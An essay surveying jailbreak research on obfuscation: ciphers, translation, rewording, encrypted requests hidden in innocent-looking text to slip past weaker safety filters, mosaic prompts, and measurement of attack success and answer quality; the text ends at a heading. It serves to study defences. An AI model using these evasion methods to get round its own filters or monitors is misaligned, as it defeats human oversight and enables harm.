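# The trade-off between obfuscating a request and keeping it understandable to the model

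## How a disguised request meets the safety check and the model

Companies that offer large language models to the public try to stop them from answering some requests, such as those for help with fraud or making weapons. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Many jailbreaks work by *obfuscation*, which means changing the form of a request so that a safety check is less likely to recognise what it asks for. People have written requests in cipher, translated them into less common languages, replaced revealing words with vaguer ones and cut sentences down to fragments.

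Each of these disguises has to hide the request's meaning from the safeguards and still convey it to the *target model*, the model whose answer the attacker wants. Text that no machine can read will pass any check that looks for harmful meaning, but it won't get a useful answer. Defenders get some protection without extra work if a disguise that fools the safeguards usually confuses the target model too. They get much less if the target model can read disguises that the safeguards can't, and each improvement in the model's reading then makes their position worse.

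### The safeguards on the way

A request to a commercial model commonly meets three safeguards. The first is a *safety classifier*, or guard, which is a separate model or rule that reads inputs, outputs or both and blocks harmful ones. If the classifier lets the request through, it goes to the target model, which has had *refusal training* to teach it to decline harmful requests. If the model answers, a classifier may check the answer before the user sees it. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts guards in roughly this way, by whether they act before, during or after the model's processing. Those that act during processing monitor the model's internal activity instead of its text.

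OpenAI describes the safeguards around GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as layers of trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse. Since GPT-5.6, some of the classifiers for cyber abuse have used the model's internal activations. The jailbreak scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from tests of the model without its production safeguards, so they cover only one layer, and an attack that succeeds against the model alone may still fail against the product.

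The same disguise can affect each layer differently. An input classifier receives the raw text and is often a smaller model than the one it protects. If it can't decode a cipher, it has only gibberish to judge. The target model may decode the cipher and still not refuse, because its refusal training dealt mostly with ordinary language. An output classifier doesn't need to decode the request if the answer is in plain language.

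In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked language models to decode enciphered texts, then repeated the test on GPT-4o with various guards, including Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard. With no guard, GPT-4o exactly reproduced 42% of the harmful instructions, averaged over four simple ciphers. Llama Guard barely changed the figure when it checked the inputs (41%). When it checked the outputs, the figure fell to 5%, and GPT-4o still decoded harmless texts at the same rate.

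The gap is striking, but the task makes the output check look better than it is, because the model was asked only to write out the hidden text, where the guard could read it. Maskey and colleagues also count many of those blocks as mistakes, because decoding a harmful question does not answer it. An attacker can also try to disguise the model's answer.

With GPT-5, OpenAI changed its refusal training from teaching the model to make a yes-or-no judgement of the user's intent to teaching it to keep its own output safe. In principle, this should make the wording of a request matter less, since a dangerous answer has the same content however the question is worded. But OpenAI reports the clearest improvement on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, which is a different problem from disguise.

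### Four disguises for one sentence

The examples below show a harmless request, "How long should I bake a rye loaf in a hot oven?", after each of the four kinds of transformation that researchers have studied most.

| Transformation | Result | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Letter shift (each letter moves one place along the alphabet) | Ipx mpoh tipvme J cblf b szf mpbg jo b ipu pwfo? | All of it survives, but it is harder to read |
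| Translation (into German) | Wie lange soll ich ein Roggenbrot in einem heißen Ofen backen? | Nearly all of it survives; "rye loaf" has become "rye bread" |
| Rewording | When should the dark northern bread come out of the heat? | Some is gone; the reader has to guess that the bread is rye |
| Shortened note | rye, hot oven, mins? | More is gone; it could be a loaf or rolls, and baking time or preheating time |

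A letter shift loses no information, because anyone who knows the rule can restore every letter. The only obstacle is the work of decoding. Translation comes close to that for a reader who knows both languages, though a language without a word for something will force a compromise. Rewording may or may not lose information. "For what time ought a loaf of rye to stay in a hot oven?" keeps the full meaning but hides none of it. The version in the table hides the rye by leaving it out.

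The difference between information that is hard to read and information that is missing matters more as models improve. A better model can learn to undo a letter shift easily, so the disguise no longer makes the request harder for it to understand. It can't recover what the shortened note omits, though it can often guess correctly from what it has learned about bread. But some notes have two sensible readings, and even a more capable model can't tell from the note which one the writer meant.

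A rule against strange-looking text would stop the shifted sentence but pass the reworded one, which is ordinary English.

### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard account of why a model that refuses a plain request would answer a disguised one. It offers two explanations and tests 30 methods, one of which is the plain request itself, on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Those models are long out of date, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same two explanations.

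Wei and colleagues called one explanation *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. A prompt can exploit this conflict without hiding the request, by including an innocent-looking instruction that the model would have to disobey in order to refuse. Sometimes the model follows the instruction. To test this explanation, the researchers reversed the instructions in one such prompt so that they encouraged refusal. The share of harmful requests that GPT-4 answered on topic fell from 25% to zero.

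The other explanation, *mismatched generalization*, concerns obfuscation. A model learns its general abilities from a large, varied body of text and its refusals from a much smaller one, so it picks up skills, such as reading encoded text, that safety training didn't cover. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) groups altered spelling, split-up words and rewording into one family because they all move a request away from what the model saw in safety training.

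The best evidence for this idea in *Jailbroken* is a comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the newer GPT-4. The researchers used Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, for both the request and the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a muddled or off-topic reply 91% of the time and an on-topic answer 3% of the time. GPT-4 refused 66% of the requests and answered the other 34%. This fits the explanation that the older model was safe against this disguise because it couldn't read it, while GPT-4's ability to read Base64 had developed faster than its ability to refuse such requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. They could observe only the models' behaviour, not the companies' training data, so their results don't prove the explanation.

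### A model with three factors

The trade-off is easier to think about with a small formula:

chance of a useful answer = P(not blocked or refused) × P(meaning recovered, given that) × answer quality

Answer quality, measured from 0 to 1, is the share of a normal answer's value that remains when the request is disguised. It is a separate term in the formula because a model can understand a disguised request and still answer it worse than usual, a loss researchers call the *jailbreak tax*. The figures below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

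| Disguise (invented figures) | Not blocked or refused | Meaning recovered | Answer quality | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain text) | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Heavy | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Success peaks at the moderate disguise. From plain text to that point, the chance of getting past the safeguards grows 25-fold, while the product of recovery and quality falls by only 28%. That chance is then 0.5, so it can at most double. Heavier disguise raises it to 0.95 but reduces the product of recovery and quality by about 93%. In general, more disguise helps the attacker as long as the proportional gain in getting past the safeguards outweighs the proportional loss in recovery and quality. Experiments that vary the strength of an encoding can test whether real curves have this shape.

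The peak is not a law, and several things would remove it.

Suppose the classifier can read everything the target model can, and lets through 2% of the harmful requests it understands. If both can read 80% of the requests under the moderate disguise, then 0.02 × 0.8 of them get past with their meaning intact. Multiplying by a quality of 0.9 gives about 0.014, which is worse for the attacker than plain text. Under the heavy disguise, most requests would still get past, but neither the classifier nor the target model could read almost any of them. The formula includes the words "given that" because the requests that get past are not a random sample. If the classifier is good, they are mainly requests that are useless to the attacker.

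Now suppose the target model recovers the request from every disguise and answers with no loss of quality, while the classifier is unchanged. Recovery and quality are then 1 for every disguise. Success rises from 0.02 to 0.5 to 0.95 as the disguise gets heavier, so the attacker's best choice is the heaviest disguise available.

A rule that blocks any odd-looking text would also flatten the peak in attack success for disguises that look odd, but it would hurt honest users. Maskey and colleagues tested a filter that rejects improbable text. With it, GPT-4o's rate of exactly decoding harmless letter-shifted texts fell from 90% to 10%, but Morse code got through as before.

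The last possibility is that the target model rarely refuses, even when the request is in plain text. In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) found that Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave harmful help on 91% of plain requests but misunderstood 97% of the same requests when they were encoded. Against a model like that, an attacker does better with plain text than with a disguise.

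The formula also describes a single attempt. At a 5% chance per attempt, twenty independent attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a request that fails once may always fail, but repeated attempts clearly helped in 2023. For each of the 32 requests in their main test set, Wei and colleagues found at least one method that worked on GPT-4 and at least one that worked on Claude v1.3.

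### Three rates that need separate counts

Three measurements go with the formula, and studies often confuse them. The *evasion rate* is the share of disguised harmful requests that a safety classifier fails to block. A high evasion rate alone may mean only that the attacker has sent noise. The *recovery rate* is the share of disguised requests whose meaning the target model correctly reconstructs. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that end in an answer judged harmful and relevant. Wang and colleagues report something close to the evasion rate separately from attack success, and they count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the model produces harmful content.

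Refusals are just as poor a guide. Wei and colleagues sorted replies by hand into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the choice. ROT13 is a letter shift of 13 places. GPT-4 refused only 22% of requests in ROT13, against 66% of those in Base64, so by a count of non-refusals ROT13 was the much better disguise. But 62% of the ROT13 replies were unclear and only 16% were on topic, less than half the figure for Base64. The ranking flips. (Each figure rests on just 32 requests.)

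The same confusion can make a model look safer than it is. Maddula put 300 harmful requests to five small open models, first in plain text and then in six altered forms, and sorted the replies into harmful help, safe response, failure to understand and indeterminate. The plain requests got harmful help 22.9% of the time and the encoded ones 0.13%. Most of this drop came from misunderstanding. Across the five models, there were 343 cases in which a plain request had got harmful help. When the same requests were encoded, 299 of those cases ended in a misunderstanding and 34 in a safe response. In one misunderstanding, Mistral 7B's reply to a request about attacking a database reported a successful decoding and then gave a recipe for tomato sauce.

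Maddula's figure for misunderstanding is probably somewhat too high, since the automated judge chose that label more often than the human checker did. The study also had no harmless requests for comparison. But in a much larger evaluation, *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found signs of misunderstanding. They ran 16 attacks on 11 models and looked for cases where a model gave a harmful answer to the plain request but a safe answer to the rewritten version. This happened in 20.3% of cases for the five smaller open models and 4.2% for the six commercial ones. In matched examples, the smaller models had often failed to parse the rewritten text.

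Tests of whether a model can recover a disguised text also need harmless texts for comparison. In the tests by Maskey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 99% of harmless texts written in a letter-shift cipher but only 64% of harmful instructions. The cipher is no harder to decode when the text is harmful, so most of the gap is presumably due to refusal. If the tests had used only harmful texts, researchers would have attributed those refusals to poor reading.

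Even an answer that is on topic may be of little use. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared five kinds of attack on seven small models. Obfuscation had the highest success rate, 62.3%, when partly harmful answers counted as successes, but only 7.1% of the replies to obfuscated requests were rated fully harmful. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) checked answers step by step and found that many supposed successes contained instructions that were factually wrong or wouldn't work. Wei and colleagues had not scored accuracy, though they thought the answers often looked sound.

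Much of the trouble comes from the judge, which is usually another program. The simplest kind looks for a stock refusal phrase at the start of the reply and counts any reply without one as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) gives an example in which the model warned at length about the danger of the request, and the phrase-matcher scored this as a jailbreak. A language model acting as judge can also fail, for instance by passing a reply that is on the same topic as the request but answers a different question. *JailMeter* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring a reply to capture the original intent and answer it completely.

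Replies to disguised requests are especially hard for automated judges to score, because the correct score depends on what the attacker originally wanted. Hong and colleagues had a widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark score the same saved replies twice. It marked between 83% and 94% of them as harmful when given the full disguised prompt, depending on which model had helped write the attack, but between 3% and 18% when given the original request.

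## Formal arguments about filters weaker than the model they protect

Filters (safety classifiers) are usually small because one as large as the model it protects would add cost and delay to every request. Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the leading commercial models are far larger. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some models, a filter much weaker than the model can't tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones, even though the model can understand them.

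The theorem concerns disguises that are hard to read, not ones that leave information out.

### Both readers get the same information

Let X be the request someone has in mind, Y the disguised text, and Z what a reader makes of that text. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X. A standard theorem called the *data-processing inequality* covers any case where Z depends on X only through Y:

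I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

In words, no amount of processing can get more information about the request out of a text than the text contains.

If a baker is equally likely to ask about a rye loaf, rye rolls, a wheat loaf or wheat rolls, it takes 2 bits to specify which one.

| What the reader receives | Information left | Best possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The full question in a letter shift | 2 bits | 100% |
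| "rye, hot oven, mins?" | 1 bit | 50% |
| "bread, hot oven, mins?" | 0 bits | 25% |

If nine in ten questions about rye are about loaves, a reader who guesses "loaf" whenever the note mentions rye will be right 90% of the time but wrong on every question about rye rolls. So an attacker with an unusual request probably loses the most by leaving details out.

The inequality limits the filter and the target model equally. If both receive the same text and surrounding conversation, a rewording that destroys a detail destroys it for both. So if the model understands a request that the filter misses, the filter must lack something other than the text. It may have less computing power or background knowledge, or lack a key or earlier message that the model has.

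The inequality also ignores effort: an encoding that took a year to undo would still contain all 2 bits.

### A lock that takes time to open

Ball and colleagues' proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. The sender multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and gives out n and a starting number r. The solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, and repeats this with each new remainder, for t squarings in total. The result is r^(2^t) mod n. There is no known general shortcut without p and q, and extra computers don't help much because each squaring depends on the result of the one before.

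The sender has a shortcut. If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77. The solver starts from r and squares ten times modulo n, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender instead computes 2^10 = 1,024 and divides it by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, leaving a remainder of 4. Then 2^4 = 16, which is the same answer. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t can be in the billions, but the sender still needs only a few thousand multiplications.

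The other half of the proof shows how to hide the puzzle in ordinary text. A language model writes by making a weighted random choice of each next word. For example, a generator of harmless prompts might be writing "How long should I bake a … loaf in a … oven?", with equal chances of picking "rye" or "wheat" for the first gap and "hot" or "moderate" for the second. Two coin flips then determine the sentence, and anyone with a copy of the generator can work out the flips from it.

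The attacker makes a puzzle, encrypts the harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, and converts the puzzle and the encrypted request into bits that look random. The generator uses those bits in place of coin flips to produce a harmless-looking prompt, and such prompts are as varied as those of honest users. The target model in the proof recovers the bits, solves the puzzle with t squarings, decrypts the request and answers it. If the decryption fails, as it almost always will with an honest prompt, the model answers the visible question.

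A filter would have to distinguish the puzzle's bits from random ones to detect anything. The proof assumes that no program can do this in far fewer than t steps, with t chosen so that the model has enough compute to do the work and the filter doesn't.

More exactly, the theorem is that for any generator of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model and an attacker, about as fast as the generator, such that the attacker's prompts can make the model produce harmful output and no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish them from innocent ones. The filter's designers may query the model freely during training, but the filter can't use the model's weights in operation. It must also accept innocent prompts with high probability, so it can't block everything.

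Changing a word in a prompt would change the recovered bits, so a filter might disrupt a hidden request by rewording the prompt. Ball and colleagues address this with a second theorem, which relies on *watermarks*, hidden statistical marks in a model's text. If some watermark survives a given class of edits, an attacker can hide a request that survives them too. No known watermark survives every edit, so the theorem doesn't cover more drastic rewordings.

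### The assumptions after the discoveries of late 2026

The main theorem assumes that both time-lock puzzles and *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that either does. In *On Sequential Functions and Fine-Grained Cryptography*, Guan and Montgomery found a formal separation between one-way functions and the step-by-step functions behind time-lock puzzles, so each assumption needs its own check.

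In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said they did not include the new "post-quantum" standards from the US standards body NIST. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the official advice more narrowly, as a warning about smaller elliptic curves, partly because it still allows RSA for some purposes. Hurst is less sure, since earlier guidance had allowed the same things.

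Which of them is right matters for the theorem. A weakness in elliptic curves would not affect the 1996 puzzle, which, like RSA, depends on the difficulty of factoring n. Anyone who could factor n quickly would have the sender's shortcut, and then even a weak filter might solve the puzzle.

The theorem would still hold in that case, because it needs only some time-lock puzzle to exist. *Time-Lock Puzzles from Lattices*, by Agrawal, Malavolta and Zhang, proposes one based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on some problems involving lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack is far from practical against the current standards. Anthropic found no better attack for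 ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and so did Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). This matters less for filters than it seems to, because Ball and colleagues never assumed the hypothesis. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* had given conditions under which the hypothesis would imply that one-way functions exist. That argument now rests on a false premise, but one-way functions may still exist. An algorithm can beat exponential time and still be too slow to use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory,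 so it gives filters no practical help.

The theorem therefore still stands, although the puzzle in its proof may need replacing.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof can use any model, and it uses one built to look for hidden puzzles. In the three-factor formula, that model has perfect recovery and no loss of answer quality by construction. Ball and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an outside body may have to filter a model without seeing its weights, and would then need a filter that works for every possible model. That's a good reply to anyone promising a universal filter, but it matters much less to a company protecting one model that it trained itself.

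The attacker would have to tell an ordinary model to treat a question about bread as a string of coin flips, and the filter would read those instructions too. If n has 2,048 bits, a common size, the puzzle takes up more than 4,000 bits. At one bit per word, the prompt would run to over 4,000 words before the attacker had hidden any of the request. The model would then have to square 600-digit numbers without a mistake, perhaps millions of times. An AI agent that can run code could do the arithmetic, but it would still need the instructions.

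Evading prompts are easy to make for the model in the proof, but the theorem provides no method of finding them for a real model. Ball and colleagues ran experiments with simple ciphers instead of time-lock puzzles, and they tested the attack on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with only two examples. Simple ciphers are much weaker than time-lock puzzles because a defender can train a small guard to undo them with little computation.

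The proof also assumes that the model answers harmful requests once it has decoded them, so a model that still refused at that point would defeat the attack. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) drew a similar conclusion in an earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, where they argued that safety can't come from adding external judgement to an untrusted model.

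### Secret codes and harmless parts

More computing power would not solve every problem of this kind. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines the limits of judging a text by its meaning, which apply to filters of any size.

Part of Glukhov and colleagues' argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour falls within a permitted set, unless the set includes all behaviours or none. A filter that has to work out what a piece of code will do therefore can't always be right. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, though checking what programs do is also hard in practice. A cautious filter can reject code it can't work out, but this would block some honest programmers' code.

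Their second argument is about answers, and it does cover texts of limited length. For any answer a filter blocks and any answer it permits, some reversible rule turns the first into the second. If the user has that rule and the model has applied it, the permitted answer is an encoded version of the blocked one, so the filter should block it too. Because this holds for every permitted answer, a filter with no information about which rules the user has must block everything or nothing.

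The logic is sound, but the rule supplies most of the information. If a codebook turns "bake it for forty minutes" into a secret recipe, the codebook already contains the recipe, and a user who has the codebook hardly needs the model. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that an attacker usually won't have the answer in advance and would need a general method such as encryption. The model must then encrypt correctly, probably with the help of a code tool. The attacker also has to get the method to the model, and the output will look strange unless it is disguised further.

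Their third argument seems to me the most serious in practice.

In what Glukhov and colleagues call a *mosaic prompt*, an attacker splits a forbidden task into harmless questions and asks them in separate conversations, so that nobody who sees only one conversation can tell what the task is. Their example is a malicious program whose separate functions are all harmless. The questions are in plain language, so the model can understand them easily, which is often not true of obfuscated requests. However, the attacker must know how to divide the task and put the answers together.

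Even a perfect reader would find nothing wrong in any single conversation, because the harmful purpose isn't in it. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling who gets access and monitoring what users do over time.

### If the filter is as capable as the model

*Capability parity* is the condition that a safety filter can understand everything the target model can. The argument for it combines the data-processing inequality with the time-lock theorem. The filter and the model get the same information from the text, so a filter with the same abilities, context and processing time can recover any request that the model can. If the filter is much weaker, the model may be able to recover requests that the filter can't. Wei and colleagues had reached a similar view from their experiments in 2023.

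Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources devoted to safety must match or exceed those devoted to capability, which goes further than their proof. They usually express the gap as t steps for the model and t^ε for the filter, where ε is between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion and ε is one half, the proof covers filters that run for up to about a million steps. It leaves open what a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power could do. Computing power is also only a rough measure of understanding. A small filter that has learned Base64 can read it as well as a huge model can, and a huge filter may not understand a rare language it wasn't trained on.

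In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues also considered a model that shares a secret key with the attacker, or that publishes a key whose secret counterpart only the model holds. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter with a realistic running time can then detect the hidden requests, even one more powerful than the model. Somebody would have to build the model to help attackers, so these cases mainly concern people using models they have reason to distrust.

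Understanding a text also doesn't always settle whether to block it. If nine in ten people who send a certain vague question have a harmless purpose, even a filter that understands the question perfectly might reasonably let it through. An attacker who sends it then gets the same answer as an honest user, which helps the attacker only if that answer also serves the harmful purpose.

Ball and colleagues raise an objection to parity themselves, which is that a company able to build a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter as the model. One answer is that a filter that only returns "allow" or "block" can make a bad decision but can't write the harmful answer. A company could also use a second copy of the target model as its filter. The copy would understand requests as well as the target does, but running it would take considerable computing, and a disguise that misled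 one copy might well mislead the other.

Monitoring the model from inside could take less computation. The model in the proof has to decrypt the hidden request before answering it, so a monitor with access to the right part of the computation could check the decrypted request without solving the puzzle. The theorems cover only filters outside the model, and Ball and colleagues conclude that defenders need access to its internals. Real models don't store a decoded request in one place, so a monitor would still have to learn what to look for.

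### If the filter reads the answer as well

A filter that reads a plain-language answer can avoid the puzzle. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are simple to build where harm is easy to recognise.

Their theorem on output filters shows that a model can produce answers that are harmful in the long run but that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The construction again hides a time-lock puzzle in the choice of words, this time in the answer. Whatever eventually determines the harm, which they compare to nature or the environment, has enough time to solve the puzzle.

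To defeat every efficient filter, the proof makes the number of squarings exponential in the model's own running time. A person who wanted instructions from such an answer would also have to do all those squarings, unless they had the shortcut. The theorem makes more sense as a warning about advice whose consequences nobody can foresee, such as a complicated business plan that quietly harms some customers, than as a description of how a jailbreaker would get an answer past a filter.

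A more realistic attack is to ask the model to encode its answer. A filter that reads both the prompt and the answer can decode the answer if the prompt contains the encoding rule and the filter is capable enough to apply it. Some companies already use classifiers that read outputs. To get past them, the attacker has to make the model write a good answer in a form that the classifier can't follow.

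## How much answer quality is lost

The theorems classify answers as harmful or safe, but an attacker also needs an answer to be correct. Studies from 2024, 2025 and 2026 measured how much jailbreaking worsens a model's answers, and all found some loss of quality for at least some jailbreaks. Their results differ on whether this loss shrinks as models improve, which a company would need to know before relying on it for protection.

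### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in 2023 that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) re-ran one of the published successes and printed three of the replies, none of which was a refusal. Translated back into English, the advice was to plan the project, gather materials, put the pieces together and test the result, which could apply to building almost anything. The published example had broken off after the opening lines, too early for a reader to notice how generic the advice was.

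Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT benchmark to catch replies like these. It has 313 forbidden requests in six categories. Leading models refuse them, but a person with internet access could answer any of them well within an hour, so it is fairly easy to tell a good answer from a bad one. A language model grades each reply, recording whether the target model refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rating how specific and how convincing the reply is. Both ratings are given from 1 to 5, then rescaled to between 0 and 1.

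score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A reply rated 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, so it scores 0.5. A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply with the lowest rating for both.

Five people rated 1,361 replies to check the StrongREJECT grader, which overrated the replies by 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that only looks for refusal phrases overrated them by 0.48. StrongREJECT still does well against newer evaluators. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled replies, and StrongREJECT came second on both, agreeing with the human labels 89.5% and 93.0% of the time. JADES, which came first, splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately.

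Souly and colleagues then tried 37 jailbreaks on three models. These included ciphers, text without vowels, translation into four languages, role-play and several kinds of rewording. On GPT-4o, only two methods scored above 0.5 on average, and the best reached 0.74. But an attacker who tried them all and kept the best reply to each request would have averaged 0.95.

A low score can mean that the model was unwilling to answer or unable to answer well. To measure ability alone, the researchers ran two tests in which the model had no reason to refuse. In the first, they gave the disguised requests to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B trained not to refuse. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models, and gave them to GPT-4o.

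The jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from the three safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin and the lowest exam scores from GPT-4o. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) call this a "willingness-capabilities trade-off" in *Jailbreak-Tuning*.

There is good evidence that some jailbreaks damage answers, but the evidence for the trade-off is weaker because Souly and colleagues measured willingness with the phrase-matching program. The program counts nonsense from a confused model as willingness. A cipher that confuses the model therefore raises its measured willingness and also ruins Dolphin's answers, which explains part of the correlation. When Souly and colleagues ranked the jailbreaks by their success on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the program's ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the program tended to rank worse methods higher.

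The exam also had only 171 questions. If true accuracy is around 80%, chance can move a score by about 6 percentage points either way, which is enough to hide a small loss but not a large one.

### Answers that can be marked

StrongREJECT gives higher scores to more convincing replies, so a confident answer with a wrong quantity could score well. Checking the answer's accuracy would take an expert, and even an expert wouldn't know how well the same model could have answered without the jailbreak.

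Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They used 1,000 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, harder competition problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. They made three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 refuse questions on one of these subjects, either with an instruction placed before the conversation or, for the two smaller sizes, by further training on examples of refusals. With the instruction alone, the 70-billion-parameter model refused 99.6% of the grade-school problems. The researchers could then jailbreak the model, mark its answers against the key and compare its score with the unrestricted model's.

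They defined the jailbreak tax as

tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

where the jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answers. The unrestricted 70B model got 93.9% of the grade-school problems right. Suppose a jailbreak gets the restricted model to answer 600 of the 1,000 problems, and 450 of those answers are right. The success rate is 60%, the jailbroken accuracy is 450/600 = 75%, and the tax is (93.9 − 75)/93.9, or about 20%.

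Nikolić and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack. The largest loss on the grade-school math problems came from PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request until the target model answers. It caused a relative drop in accuracy of about 91%, which would take the 70B model from 93.9% to roughly 8%.

Some other attacks barely reduce accuracy. Adding an instruction that cancelled the ban left accuracy unchanged, which also shows that the ban itself had not damaged the model. Fine-tuning the model to answer again largely preserved accuracy, as did filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions. Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the request, so the model has no obfuscated text to decipher. Murphy and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks similarly left three of four OpenAI models with about their usual MMLU scores.

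*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports a small test on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with a jailbreak prompt than with a nearly identical prompt that lacked the jailbreak. The methods that lose little answer quality all leave the question itself in plain language.

PAIR's result seems inconsistent with StrongREJECT, where PAIR was among the most effective jailbreaks. The results probably differ because the questions do. A loosely reworded request for general advice can still get the advice, but a maths problem gets the wrong answer if the rewording changes a single number. StrongREJECT's grader would also miss some errors that an answer key catches. If this explanation is right, the loss from rewording depends heavily on how exact the answer has to be, and a request for a precise procedure may be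 more like the maths problem.

The refusals in these tests were artificial, so the researchers also tested a model's real safety training. They had GPT-4o rewrite the grade-school problems to involve crime while keeping the numbers, so a problem about selling watermelons might become one about selling poison. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the problems in this new set, called EvilMath.

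A wrong answer to a jailbroken EvilMath question might be caused by the rewriting rather than the jailbreak. As a control, GPT-4o also rewrote each original problem to create UnicornMath, which uses unicorns, potions and other things that are harmless but just as unexpected in a maths exercise. The researchers kept an EvilMath question only if the target model had solved the UnicornMath version of the same problem. This control was necessary because Llama 3.1 405B got 95.1% on the original problems but only 52.0% on UnicornMath, with no jailbreak involved.

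Compared with the UnicornMath baseline, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% of its accuracy when jailbroken. PAIR and a related method, TAP, got it to answer more than 99% of the time. The 26% loss is much smaller than 91%, and it is probably the study's best guide to what happens with a commercial model.

Souly and colleagues' trade-off between success rate and answer quality did not reappear. On the grade-school problems, TAP and a method that adds a machine-optimised string of characters to the question had similar success rates but very different taxes, as did PAIR and fine-tuning on the biology questions. Eight kinds of attack are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but they show that an attacker can get a high success rate without a heavy loss of quality. The tax was not consistently higher on harder problems either. PAIR's tax was more than 80% on the hardest competition problems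 and even higher on the grade-school ones.

The formula measures accuracy only on the problems a model answers, which can make a jailbreak look better than it is. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) uses the same method and reports a jailbroken model that gave a final answer to 80% of the hardest competition problems and a correct answer to 19%. The unrestricted model got 22% right. The jailbroken model's accuracy on the problems it answered was 19/80, or about 24%, so its tax was −8% and the jailbreak had apparently made it better at maths. If unanswered problems count as wrong, the tax was 14%. Lu and colleagues attribute the negative figures to a selection effect, in which the hardest problems are the most likely to go unanswered and those that remain are easier.

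### Smaller losses in stronger models

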